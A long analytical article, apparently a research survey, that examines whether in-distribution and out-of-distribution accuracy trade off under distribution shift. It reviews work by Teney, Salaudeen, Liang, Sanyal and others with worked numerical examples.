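On Waterbirds, they attribute the success of the best version of selective mixup entirely to this resampling, and the best plain resampling worked just as well. The trade-off between methods on Waterbirds is therefore largely a choice about how much weight to give the small groups.

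Waterbirds is also an artificial dataset, so it is weak evidence about real-world data. It does not show that a trade-off is unavoidable either, since a classifier that classified every bird correctly would be best on both measures.

On WildTime-arXiv, resampling explains part of the benefit of selective mixup. Some of the trade-off there may therefore come from changes in how common each subject is, rather than from spurious features in the text. For example, suppose some abstracts fit two categories equally well, and 60% of them belonged to the first category in the old period but only 40% do in the new one. A classifier that always chooses the first category for these abstracts is right 60% of the time in the old period and 40% in the new one. Choosing the second category reverses these figures. Accuracy on the old abstracts then does trade off against accuracy on the new ones, but making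 the classifier ignore some feature of the text would not resolve this.

### Does the pattern depend on the severity of the shift?

Teney and colleagues propose that the relationship between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy depends on how severe the distribution shift is. As the shift grows, more of the features that predict the label in training become misleading, and ID accuracy becomes a worse guide to OOD accuracy.

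| Shift | Expected pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Rising line | ImageNet to ImageNetV2 |
| Larger | Vertical line or no trend | Sketches to photographs |
| Severe | Falling line | Camelyon17 |
| Extreme | Horizontal line at low accuracy | Infographics to quick drawings |

They attribute the vertical lines to underspecification, where the training data doesn't determine which of several useful features a model should rely on. They attribute the falling lines to misspecification, where the training objective itself conflicts with OOD accuracy. In the extreme case, hardly anything the model has learned is useful on the new data.

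Teney and colleagues describe this ordering as informal, and it has at least two problems. They don't measure severity separately from the pattern it is supposed to explain. Camelyon17 also shows either a vertical or a falling line depending on which models are plotted, even though the shift is the same. Theory for linear classifiers suggests that the kind of shift also matters, since a large shift that weakens all features equally leaves a perfect rising line.

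Teney and colleagues cite experiments from *Generalized but not Robust* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) in support of the ordering. Gokhale and colleagues compared ordinary training with four ways of improving OOD accuracy, on three tasks. In one task, natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They trained models for this task on the SNLI dataset and tested them on ten OOD sets. Three of these sets belong to HANS, a test for models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words. The averages below, for HANS and for the other seven sets, are calculated from the published scores.

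| Training | ID | All ten OOD sets | HANS (three sets) | Other seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6% | 61.7% | 46.1% | 68.4% |
| Second dataset added | 87.8% | 63.3% | 50.8% | 68.7% |
| Altered copies of sentences added | 87.2% | 63.1% | 50.7% | 68.5% |
| Debiasing method | 81.8% | 63.4% | 51.2% | 68.6% |
| Easiest 90% of data removed | 62.6% | 65.8% | 59.6% | 68.4% |

The first two columns of figures show the inverse pattern. The model trained on filtered data has the lowest ID accuracy and the highest average OOD accuracy. The filter removes examples that simple models classify easily, on the theory that these are the most likely to contain shortcuts.

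However, nearly all of the OOD gain comes from HANS. Average accuracy on the other seven sets hardly changes. The trade-off therefore appears where the test targets the shortcuts that the filter is meant to remove. The filter is also a poor choice for most purposes, since it lowers ID accuracy by 27 points and raises average OOD accuracy by four.

On the other two tasks, the same kinds of method mostly moved ID and OOD accuracy in the same direction. In question answering, adding more datasets raised ID accuracy from 63.8% to 65.1% and OOD accuracy from 32.9% to 42.7%, while filtering lowered them to 49.6% and 21.4%. In digit recognition, a debiasing method raised ID accuracy from 98.4% to 98.9% and OOD accuracy from 46.0% to 68.7%, while filtering again lowered both.

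Teney and colleagues attribute the rising pattern in question answering to a milder shift, but the accuracy losses give little support for this. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from ID to OOD data by about 28 points in language inference, 31 points in question answering and 52 points in digit recognition. These losses are an imperfect measure of a shift's severity, because some test sets are simply harder. But by this measure, language inference had the smallest shift, and it was the only task with an inverse pattern. The pattern seems to depend more on whether the OOD test penalises a particular shortcut than on how much accuracy models lose on that test.

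### A curve between majority and minority groups

Liang and colleagues' mixing formulas, described earlier, show how a model can gain ID accuracy while losing accuracy on a minority group. To find out whether real models do this, the team trained 500 models on each of six image datasets, varying the architecture, training time and other settings. Three of the datasets contain a spurious correlation, such as one where most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. The other three have a rare group but no such correlation.

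On the datasets with spurious correlations, plotting accuracy on the minority group against accuracy on the majority gives a crescent-shaped curve. Over part of the curve, minority accuracy falls as majority accuracy rises. Beyond a turning point, both rise. One plausible reason is that models first learn the shortcut, which helps only the majority, and then learn the core feature, which helps both groups. The curve appears in networks pretrained on ImageNet and in networks trained from scratch. It also appears with several training methods designed for robustness.

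Liang and colleagues tested whether the spurious correlation causes the curvature. They used 10,000 photographs of birds, planes, horses and cars, and the task was to separate things that fly from things that stay on land. The spurious feature was whether the object was an animal or a vehicle. They fixed the total number of images, the size of each class and the number of animals and vehicles, and changed only how strongly the label and the spurious feature were correlated. A stronger correlation gave a more curved relation. The probit transform straightened the relation on datasets without a spurious correlation, but not on those with one.

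Teney and colleagues cite this work as support, but the crescent differs in shape from the pattern they found on Camelyon17. OOD accuracy on Camelyon17 rises and then falls as ID accuracy increases, so the conflict is among the models with the highest ID accuracy. In the crescent, the conflict is among weaker models, and the models with the highest majority accuracy are past the range where it occurs. The crescent is therefore evidence of an inverse trend over part of the range, not of a trade-off at the frontier.

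Overall OOD accuracy can also rise while minority accuracy falls. If majority accuracy rises from 60% to 80% and minority accuracy falls from 55% to 45%, accuracy on a test set with equal numbers from each group rises from 57.5% to 62.5%.

The curve makes it less reliable to estimate OOD accuracy from how often models agree on unlabelled data. Liang and colleagues found that this estimate is too high when there is a spurious correlation. They suggest that models relying on the same shortcut make the same mistakes, and so agree even when they are wrong.

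### Photographs that better models get wrong

An inverse trend can also hold across a whole test set. Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) deliberately built such a test set in *Deconstructing Distributions*. They first looked at how accuracy on a single image changes as models get better overall. For most images it rises or stays the same, but for some it falls. For example, weak models classify one photograph of corn cobs as a honeycomb. Somewhat better models rule out honeycomb but do not yet assign high probability to corn, so their predictions are less certain than those of the weak models.

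Kaplun and colleagues scored each image by adding up the drops in accuracy on that image as the models' overall accuracy rises. For example, if models with overall accuracies of 50, 60, 70 and 80% get an image right 90, 60, 70 and 30% of the time, the drops of 30 and 40 points give a score of 0.7.

They applied this score to the test images of CINIC-10, using several ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. To avoid mislabelled or ambiguous images, they first kept only those that a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, had classified correctly. They then took the 100 highest-scoring images from each of the ten classes. On the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10-Neg, accuracy fell by nearly 20 points as accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%. The pattern also held for DenseNet-121, a network they hadn't used to choose the images.

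Miller and colleagues found that models' accuracy on CINIC-10, the dataset that contains CIFAR-10-Neg, rises almost perfectly linearly with their accuracy on CIFAR-10. A strong positive trend on a whole dataset can therefore coexist with an inverse trend on part of it. CIFAR-10-Neg consists of images that weaker models get right and stronger ones get wrong, so it is an extreme case of the reweighting that Mania and Sra's conditions rule out.

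Kaplun and colleagues chose the images to produce an inverse trend, so their result can't be used to estimate how often such trends occur naturally. They also didn't identify a spurious feature that would explain the errors. Among networks pretrained on ImageNet, those with higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 also did better on the chosen images, so high accuracy on CIFAR-10 doesn't require getting these images wrong.

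### Is it still good advice to maximise ID accuracy?

Wenzel and colleagues advised practitioners to maximise ID accuracy and doubted that reducing a model's capacity would make it more robust. Miller and colleagues suggested that a correlation between ID and OOD accuracy could let developers focus on a single measure. Teney and colleagues reply that such advice assumes the correlation is always positive. If OOD accuracy rises and then falls as ID accuracy increases, a developer seeking the best OOD accuracy has to raise ID accuracy at first and later give some of it up. Teney and colleagues recommend tracking performance on several distributions or checking predictions on a set of representative examples.

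Reviewers of the paper objected that this was unsurprising, and that earlier researchers had described the pattern as common without claiming it was universal. Teney and colleagues answered that later studies had assumed the pattern held and used it to choose models, so those studies couldn't detect exceptions. They also argued that they didn't need to survey many datasets, because a few counterexamples are enough to show that an inverse correlation can occur.

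That argument counters the claim that trade-offs never happen, but a developer also needs to know how likely one is. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult to estimate. As large-scale support they cite *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), which compared five optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a model's weights) on about ten datasets with a wide range of settings. In the three typical patterns it found, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy at an increasing, constant or decreasing rate. The study therefore supports the claim that the relation varies but adds little evidence of inverse correlations. The main exception was Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset of coloured digits in which the relation between colour and label reverses at test time.

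*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 56 image models on a different task, detecting inputs unlike their training data. Detection improved with in-distribution accuracy up to the level of a standard ResNet-50. Above that level, more accurate models were slightly worse at detection, but the relationship was very weak (rank correlation −0.08).

No one would normally train 24 deliberately different final layers, as Teney and colleagues did on Camelyon17, and they have not confirmed the pattern in whole networks trained this way. A developer who trained such a set would still have to find the models that generalise well OOD. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* explains that ID data cannot identify them, so the developer needs other information, such as a small OOD validation set or an expert's judgement of which features a model uses. Without that information, deliberately accepting lower ID accuracy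 is risky, because models on the rising side of the curve have both lower ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy.

A developer with the right knowledge of the task can improve on both sides of the Camelyon17 trade-off, which Teney and colleagues observed among final layers trained on fixed DenseNet features. They note that the leading methods on Camelyon17 use extra knowledge about the task, and exceed both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in the paper's experiments. For instance, someone who knows that stain colour varies between hospitals could train a model on recoloured images.

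## Do averages and benchmark design hide a trade-off?

The rising trends come from standard tests of out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Two 2025 papers led by Olawale Salaudeen argue that these tests are poor at revealing harm from spurious features. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, by Salaudeen, Chiou, Weng and Koyejo, argues that the shifts in most popular benchmarks leave the spurious features useful. The other paper, by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, argues that averaging over a whole test set hides large subsets on which more accurate models do worse.

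### When can a benchmark reveal reliance on spurious features?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues start from the observations that ordinary training (ERM) often has the highest out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and that OOD accuracy usually rises with in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Both seem to contradict the usual account of spurious features. If models exploit features that fail on new data, ERM should do badly in OOD tests, and higher ID accuracy should not help. As an example of the first observation, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms on the seven datasets in their DomainBed suite and found that carefully implemented ERM reached state-of-the-art performance on all of them.

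Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues attribute both observations to the benchmarks. They call a benchmark misspecified if its distribution shift doesn't make the spurious features harmful, because a model can then use every correlation in the training data and still do well on the test. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the four researchers, states that for a test to be useful, the non-causal correlations must either reverse or have a sufficiently reduced signal-to-noise ratio out of distribution.

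The two-feature model from earlier shows what "sufficiently" can mean. Suppose that out of distribution the spurious feature has mean m·y and standard deviation s, where both m and s were 1 in training. A rule that gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a positive weight b has an OOD accuracy of Φ((1 + bm) / √(1 + b²s²)). The core feature alone scores Φ(1), or 84.1%. Using the spurious feature therefore lowers OOD accuracy when:

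- 1 + bm < √(1 + b²s²)

If the noise doesn't change, this gives the earlier result that a reversed correlation always does harm and a weakened one does harm only below a threshold. If the mean stays the same and the noise grows, the noise variance has to more than triple before equal weights do harm. With b = 0.5, it has to grow more than fivefold.

A harmful shift can also break "accuracy on the line", the pattern in which models that are more accurate on the original data are also more accurate on the new data. If the spurious correlation reverses and the models differ mainly in how much they use the spurious feature, those that are more accurate on the original data do worse on the new data. According to Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold. They infer that a benchmark where researchers still see the pattern does not meet those conditions.

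That inference depends on which models the researchers plot. Suppose three classifiers use the weights (1, 0.5), but each adds a different amount of random error to the weighted sum, as a badly trained network might. The table gives their accuracies when the correlation reverses.

| Variance of the random error | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, m = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.6% | 57.9% |
| 1.25 | 82.9% | 62.4% |
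| 0 | 91.0% | 67.3% |

On the probit scale, each OOD accuracy is exactly one third of the ID accuracy, so the three classifiers lie on a rising line. The shift is still very harmful, since a classifier that used only the core feature would score 84.1% on the new data. A rising line is therefore good evidence of a harmless shift only if the models differ in how much they rely on the spurious feature. Teney and colleagues doubt that most collections of models differ enough in that reliance.

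The absence of a rising line is also weak evidence that a benchmark is good, because a test that every model fails, or one where the differences between models are mostly noise, won't produce a line either. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article based on interviews with Salaudeen and Koyejo, lists the paper's recommendations, one of which is to prioritise benchmarks without accuracy on the line. A researcher who followed only that recommendation could choose an uninformative test.

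### Which benchmarks pass?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts that includes Camelyon17. They found that most leading datasets still show accuracy on the line and are probably misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They suggest building better tests from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change how features relate to the label. For example, being at home on a weekday may have predicted unemployment fairly well in 2019 but poorly in 2020.

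Colored MNIST meets the condition by design. Digit colour agrees with the label in 90% of cases in one domain and 80% in another, and disagrees in 90% of cases in the third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that the baseline methods had high accuracy in the first two domains and poor accuracy in the third. Adding a domain with 70% agreement didn't help much, but adding one where colour usually disagreed with the label brought the worst accuracy much closer to the rest.

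Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues started from two observations, the first being that ERM can match specialised methods. The failure of all the baselines complicates it, because a tie could mean either that the shift is harmless or that every method fails under it.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) divides benchmarks in a similar way, although its question is when an algorithm can learn to remove a spurious feature. It groups Colored MNIST with Waterbirds and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, because their spurious signals are simple and change strongly. It contrasts them with DomainBed-style shifts, which are subtler and involve many features at once.

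Even on Colored MNIST, having access to colour harms ERM much less when there is more training data. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, ERM trained on 500 images had an OOD accuracy of 69%, compared with 82% for a reference model that saw the digits in grey. With 2,000 images and an equally strong shift, the figures were 90% and 93%.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report that, across all the models they trained, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation between 0.80 and 0.99 on each of seven other OOD sets from DomainBed, WILDS and chest X-ray collections. All seven would therefore fail a test that treats a strong positive correlation as a sign of misspecification.

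Two of the seven are hospitals in Camelyon17, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.80. But Miller and colleagues used Camelyon17 as their clearest example of a dataset without a linear trend, and Teney and colleagues found falling trends on it. Whether a dataset passes can depend on the models and the hospital, so the correlation is an unreliable way to classify benchmarks.

### Is the argument circular?

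Benchmarks where more accurate models generalise better are evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend giving those benchmarks less weight, but if researchers did so before counting how often the trade-off occurs, the count would be biased towards finding one.

Their explanation to Stanford HAI suggests that a benchmark has to suit its purpose. They accept that models can use all the correlations in their training data and still do well under some shifts. They call this an ideal setting, in which ordinary machine learning works by default. They object to treating success there as evidence about other settings. A developer of a diagnostic system needs to know what happens when a shortcut fails, which can't be learned from a test where the shortcut keeps working.

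This is a good reason not to use such benchmarks to compare methods for removing spurious features. But any estimate of how often accuracy and robustness conflict has to include the benchmarks with a rising line. The finding that most leading datasets have one is evidence that conflicts are uncommon in the shifts researchers have collected. Those shifts may not be typical of the ones that occur in deployment, which is a reason to collect more of them but not to drop the existing results.

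Researchers can also avoid the circularity by checking the condition without looking at the trend. On Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, they know the spurious feature and how its relation to the label changes, so they can tell that the test is suitable before training any models. This is much harder for tissue images or satellite photographs, where nobody has listed the spurious features.

### How OODSelect works

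Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues search the OOD sets of existing benchmarks for subsets on which more accurate models do worse. Their method, OODSelect, uses only a record of which models got which examples right, not the content of the examples.

To build this record, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset, all on the same ID data but with different architectures, pretraining and training settings. The record is a matrix Z with one row per model and one column per OOD example. An entry is 1 if the model classified the example correctly and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented matrix for three models and six images.

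| Model | ID accuracy | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Image 6 | Accuracy on all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| L | 75% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| M | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 67% |

A selection vector s marks each example in the subset with 1 and the rest with 0. The vector (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) keeps the last three images. On these, K scores 67% and both L and M score 33%. Without the probit transform, the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on these images is +1 for all six and −0.87 for the selected three.

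A real OOD set can have more than 100,000 examples, so nobody can try every subset. OODSelect instead allows each entry of s to take any value between 0 and 1, which makes it possible to improve the vector gradually by gradient descent. With sⱼ for the entry that belongs to example j, the method computes and minimises:

- accuracy of model i on the subset = Σⱼ sⱼZᵢⱼ / Σⱼ sⱼ
- objective = correlation between ID accuracy and subset accuracy + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

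The second term in the objective penalises a total that differs from S, the number of examples the researchers want, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Salaudeen and colleagues calculate the correlation after a probit transform. Their search can stop at a good subset that isn't the best one, so a dataset may contain larger inverse subsets than they found.

They also split the models into three groups, using 60% to choose the examples, 20% to choose between versions of the selection, and 20% to measure the reported correlation. A subset of examples that merely fit the quirks of a few models would not show an inverse trend in the last group.

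### How large the subsets are

Salaudeen and colleagues defined an inverse trend as a correlation of −0.3 or below and looked for the largest subset with such a trend. The chest X-ray models learned from four collections to tell whether an image shows any abnormal finding, and the OOD images came from a fifth. The OOD images in Terra Incognita are wildlife photographs from a new camera location, those in VLCS are photographs of everyday objects from another dataset, and those in PACS are sketches of objects that the models had seen only in photographs, paintings and cartoons.

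The table shows the largest subset for each. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less. The last column gives the correlation on an equally large set of the examples that models misclassified most often.

| OOD set | Selected examples | Share | Correlation, all data | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset | Correlation, hardest examples |
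|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 25,000 of 52,823 | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | +0.28 | 0.54 |
| VLCS | 800 of 2,656 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
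| Terra Incognita | 1,500 of 6,122 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| PACS | 250 of 3,929 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | +0.35 | 0.19 |

For chest X-rays, the figures in the table come from repeated resampling. In a plot of the individual models, the correlation falls further, from 0.86 on all the data to −0.60 on the subset. The correlation is more strongly negative on smaller subsets, and with 30,000 X-rays (42% of the data) it is −0.99. For CivilComments, the next size tested was 50,000 comments, where the correlation was back at 0.98, so the largest subset with a negative correlation could be considerably bigger than the table suggests.

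The evidence for an inverse trend is weak on PACS and hospital 5, where the rank correlations are positive and the trend seems to come from a minority of models with extreme scores. Salaudeen and colleagues write that their conclusions don't change when they use rank correlations, which is true of chest X-rays and CivilComments but not of PACS or hospital 5.

The 77% of X-rays in the table could include many on which all the models do about equally well, so the figure does not mean that better models do worse on 77% of the X-rays. In the invented matrix, half of the images form an inverse subset, but only image 4 favours a weaker model. All three models get image 5 right and image 6 wrong, so those two images make the subset larger without changing which model comes first. To find a large inverse subset, OODSelect mainly has to leave out the examples that favour the better models.

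A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy falls. Averaging over tens of thousands of examples removes most of the random variation, so even a small decline can produce a correlation near −1. If models with ID accuracies of 70, 80 and 90% scored 75.0, 74.9 and 74.8% on a subset, the correlation would be −1, but the most accurate model would score only 0.2 points lower than the least accurate. To judge whether an inverse subset matters, we also need the slope of the trend.

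### Examples chosen to produce the result

OODSelect picks examples because they produce an inverse trend, so it's not surprising that it finds one. Kaplun and colleagues had already built an inverse test set by picking photographs that better models got wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues ran controls that rule out some of the less interesting explanations.

Using separate models to measure the correlation rules out pure chance as the cause of the reversal. If the right and wrong answers on each X-ray varied randomly from model to model, examples that favoured weak models in one group of models would not favour them in another. The smaller sample size doesn't cause the reversal either, because random subsets of the same size had strong positive correlations, close to those for the full data.

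Models in different groups could still share weaknesses, since a ResNet-50 in one group closely resembles a ResNet-152 in another. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the test, keeping each architecture family in a single group, for instance by choosing examples with ResNets and measuring the correlation with vision transformers. This changed the strength of the correlations but not the conclusions. Their detailed example uses chest X-rays, the dataset with the strongest inverse trends, so it provides little evidence about the weaker cases.

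The subsets might also just contain difficult examples. To check this, Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlation on the most misclassified examples, and it was usually near zero. For small sets, this may be because almost every model gets every example wrong, which leaves no differences to correlate. Results for larger sets vary. In the table, the correlations on the hardest examples are strongly positive for chest X-rays and CivilComments, in clear contrast to the selected subsets. For VLCS and Terra Incognita they are −0.23 and −0.22, too close to the results for the selected subsets to separate the two with confidence. At some sizes the hardest examples also show an inverse trend, such as a correlation of −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest X-rays.

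Wrong labels in the test set could cause such a trend without any spurious feature. Suppose some healthy lungs are labelled as diseased. Classifiers that recognise the true condition in 70, 80 and 90% of these cases will match the wrong label in 30, 20 and 10%, so better classifiers appear to do worse. Kaplun and colleagues tried to exclude mislabelled photographs before making their selection. Salaudeen and colleagues rely on the comparison with the hardest examples, which would include many of the mislabelled ones.

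Results from vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, are also relevant to this explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues tested these models on the tasks without training them on the ID data. On the selected examples, ID accuracy and subset accuracy were positively correlated for every image dataset. The lowest correlations were 0.62 for VLCS, 0.78 for PACS, 0.84 for Terra Incognita, 0.94 for chest X-rays and 1.00 for Camelyon17.

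Wrong labels would also penalise the better vision-language models, so these results suggest that the inverse trends come mostly from what the other models learned in training. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that the results do not prove that vision-language models are robust. If the models never trained on the dataset, neither set of images is in-distribution for them. But many of the datasets are public, so the models may have seen both sets during pretraining.

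The controls have one large gap because Salaudeen and colleagues held out models but not examples. They measured the inverse trend on the same X-rays they had selected for showing it. To show that the trend applies to a kind of patient, they would need a rule for recognising such patients and a test of that rule on new X-rays. Without these, the trend is shown only for the selected images, and a hospital can't use it to predict which of its patients a more accurate model will serve worse.

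### What the subsets contain

Salaudeen and colleagues describe their subsets as semantically coherent, meaning that the examples in them have something in common. One piece of evidence is that, on every dataset, subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random selection would produce, even though each was selected separately. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of examples in both subsets divided by the number in at least one. This shows that the search tends to select the same examples, but those examples needn't share any property that a person could name.

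Chest X-rays come with patient information, which allows a more direct check. A category for less common conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, applied to 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set. Sex, race and the presence of medical devices also differed by statistically significant amounts. The share of X-rays with no abnormal finding was almost the same, at 39% and 38%, so a change in label proportions doesn't explain the trend. But the seven-point difference in pleural conditions is far too small to define the subset, which leaves out many patients who have these conditions and includes many who don't.

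In Terra Incognita, the selected photographs include infrared images and partly hidden bobcats, while the excluded ones include daylight shots with the bobcat in the centre. This is consistent with models relying on daylight or a clear central view, but most of the datasets lack the information needed for a systematic comparison.

Salaudeen and colleagues also had AI models caption the images and suggest what distinguished the selected ones. For Terra Incognita the suggestions were plausible, such as frost, motion blur and glare. But one suggestion for VLCS, which contains photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, was X-ray images, and one for the sketches in PACS was extreme weather. The researchers acknowledge that the method was unreliable and that people may be unable to perceive or describe some of the features that models use.

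The results show that the subsets with an inverse trend can be large, and that the trend carries over to other models trained on the same data. There is a plausible candidate for the feature responsible in only a few cases, so the results do not establish that spurious correlations cause these failures. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the abstract of the conference version that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of aggregation, where another version of the abstract has "often".

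The subsets also don't show a trade-off at the frontier, because some other model might be best both on the subset and on everything else.

### Can a correlation that holds on average be spurious?

Salaudeen and colleagues discuss another reading of their results, attributed to Wenzel and colleagues, in which a correlation that still improves average accuracy on the new data is not spurious, even if it causes errors on some examples. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the training and test data can share the same bias. If some occupations are mostly male in both, a system that infers occupation from gender will look accurate on average but keep making mistakes about the women in those jobs.

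In a medical case that Koyejo describes to Stanford HAI, researchers trained a model to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, so a model that relies on the tube can miss undiagnosed patients.

Doctors at other hospitals insert chest tubes too, so an ordinary OOD test might not expose a model's reliance on them. Suppose that each of two hospitals has 100 patients with a collapsed lung, of whom 80 have a tube. At each hospital, a model that uses only the tube finds those 80 patients and misses the other 20. A model that uses only the lung finds 75, including 15 of the 20 without a tube. If the two models make the same number of errors on healthy patients, the tube model is more accurate at both hospitals, and the two models fit a rising trend between accuracy at one hospital and accuracy at the other.

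The tube has the same relation to the label at both hospitals, so it is not spurious between them, but it is spurious between a population that includes treated patients and one of only undiagnosed patients. The view that Salaudeen and colleagues attribute to Wenzel and colleagues is therefore reasonable for a developer who cares equally about every error and expects the mix of patients to stay the same. A developer who wants to find undiagnosed patients needs the accuracy for that group, because choosing a model by its average accuracy over all patients will lead to the wrong choice.

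Even in this case, a developer may be able to help the smaller group without lowering the average. A model that relied on the tube when there was one and on the lung's appearance when there was not would find 95 of the 100 patients at each hospital, including 15 of the 20 without a tube.

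## Do label noise, model size and training time create a trade-off?

Wrong labels in the training data, model size and training time can all affect whether the same shift produces a rising or a falling trend. One reason is that they affect how many training examples a model memorises, which means fitting an example through details that don't help classify any other.

### Fitting wrong labels

Large neural networks can fit every label in their training data, including the wrong ones. Sanyal and colleagues studied how this affects out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. If a photograph of a gull is labeled "landbird", the model can't use the bird's shape to fit the label, so it has to use something else, such as a chance pattern of pixels in one corner. They call features like this, which are irrelevant to the task, "nuisance features". On in-distribution (ID) data these features vary at random,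 so a model can rely slightly on many of them and lose little accuracy. But if a shift moves many of them in a harmful direction, the small effects add up.

They first tested this on Colored MNIST. The task was to tell digits below five from the rest, and colour predicted the label less well in the test data than in the training data. They flipped some training labels at random and trained small networks of different widths until the networks fitted every label. When few labels were wrong, networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy, but when more were wrong, they had lower OOD accuracy.

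Sanyal and colleagues' larger experiment used satellite images of five kinds of site. They paired each kind with a region of the world, and 90% of the training images followed the pairing, so the region was a spurious feature. The OOD images came from a later period. They applied label noise with probability 0.5 and fine-tuned more than 400 networks with different architectures, widths, learning rates and regularisation.

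| Training labels | Did the networks fit every label? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Yes | Inverse |
| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | No | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

All three comparisons included the spurious correlation, so it was not enough to invert the trend by itself. When Sanyal and colleagues kept the label noise but removed the link between region and label, ID and OOD accuracy were almost uncorrelated. The inverse trend therefore needed both label noise and the spurious correlation. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that models learn an easy spurious feature first and neglect the harder core features, which they then use as extra nuisance features to memorise wrong labels.

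A noise level of 0.5 is extreme, but the task remains learnable. Even with half the labels wrong, the right label is four times as common as any wrong one if the errors are spread evenly over the other four classes. The third comparison also mixes several causes, because the networks that didn't fit every label include some that stopped training early, some with stronger regularisation and some that were narrower. It shows that incomplete fitting is associated with a positive trend, but it doesn't show which of these measures a developer should choose.

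The inverse trend also does not establish a trade-off among the best achievable models. In a simulation with linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues found that stronger regularisation raised both ID and OOD accuracy. A developer with noisy labels may therefore be able to improve both by not fitting the noise.

### Why more data can make it worse

Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the OOD error of a linear classifier. They assume that the core features determine the label without error and that the shift changes only the nuisance features. The classifier must also meet three conditions:

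- Every nuisance feature it uses has a weight of at least τ and at most M, ignoring the sign, so none of these weights is negligible.
- On average, the shift moves the nuisance features against the classifier's weights. The average movement, counting features with larger weights more, is at least γ.
- The classifier's scores are small enough for the shift to overturn them. If k is the number of nuisance features it uses and C is its highest positive score, C is at most kτγ.

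For any input with a positive score, the shift then changes the answer with a probability of at least:

- 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

Here σ measures how much each feature's movement varies around its average. As an invented example, suppose every nuisance weight is 0.1, the shift moves each feature by 0.25 on average in the harmful direction, σ is 0.5 and the highest score is 1. With 40 nuisance features, the bound is zero. With 60, the shift changes at least 57% of the answers, and with 80 at least 92%. The bound rises because the classifier uses more nuisance features, each as harmful as before.

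This explains how a larger dataset can lower OOD accuracy. If 20% of labels are wrong, a dataset of 300 examples has about 60 wrong labels and one of 3,000 has about 600. Fitting the additional wrong labels takes more nuisance features and larger weights. The extra correct labels help the classifier learn the core feature, so ID accuracy still rises. In the simulation, which had one core feature and 299 nuisance features, larger datasets raised ID accuracy with or without label noise. They raised OOD accuracy when the labels were clean but lowered it when 20% were wrong.

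But the simulation makes the second condition easy to meet. Sanyal and colleagues first trained each classifier and then built a shift that moved every nuisance feature against that classifier's own weights. A natural shift isn't designed around a particular model, and Miller and colleagues' theorem suggests that one in a random direction would do little damage. Sanyal and colleagues also tried other directions. The trend was most strongly inverse when the shift directly opposed the weights, and it became positive as the angle between them approached 90 degrees. The satellite experiment doesn't have this weakness, because it tested all its networks on the same later images.

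### Larger models and memorised minorities

A model can also memorise correctly labelled examples that don't fit a shortcut, such as the few waterbirds on land. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) asked whether larger models do this more in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. An overparameterised model has more parameters than it needs to fit every training example.

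Sagawa and colleagues used Waterbirds and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The CelebA task was to tell blond hair from other hair. Gender was the spurious feature because fewer than 1% of the training images show blond men. The researchers upweighted the small groups by dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the data, so that all four groups counted equally.

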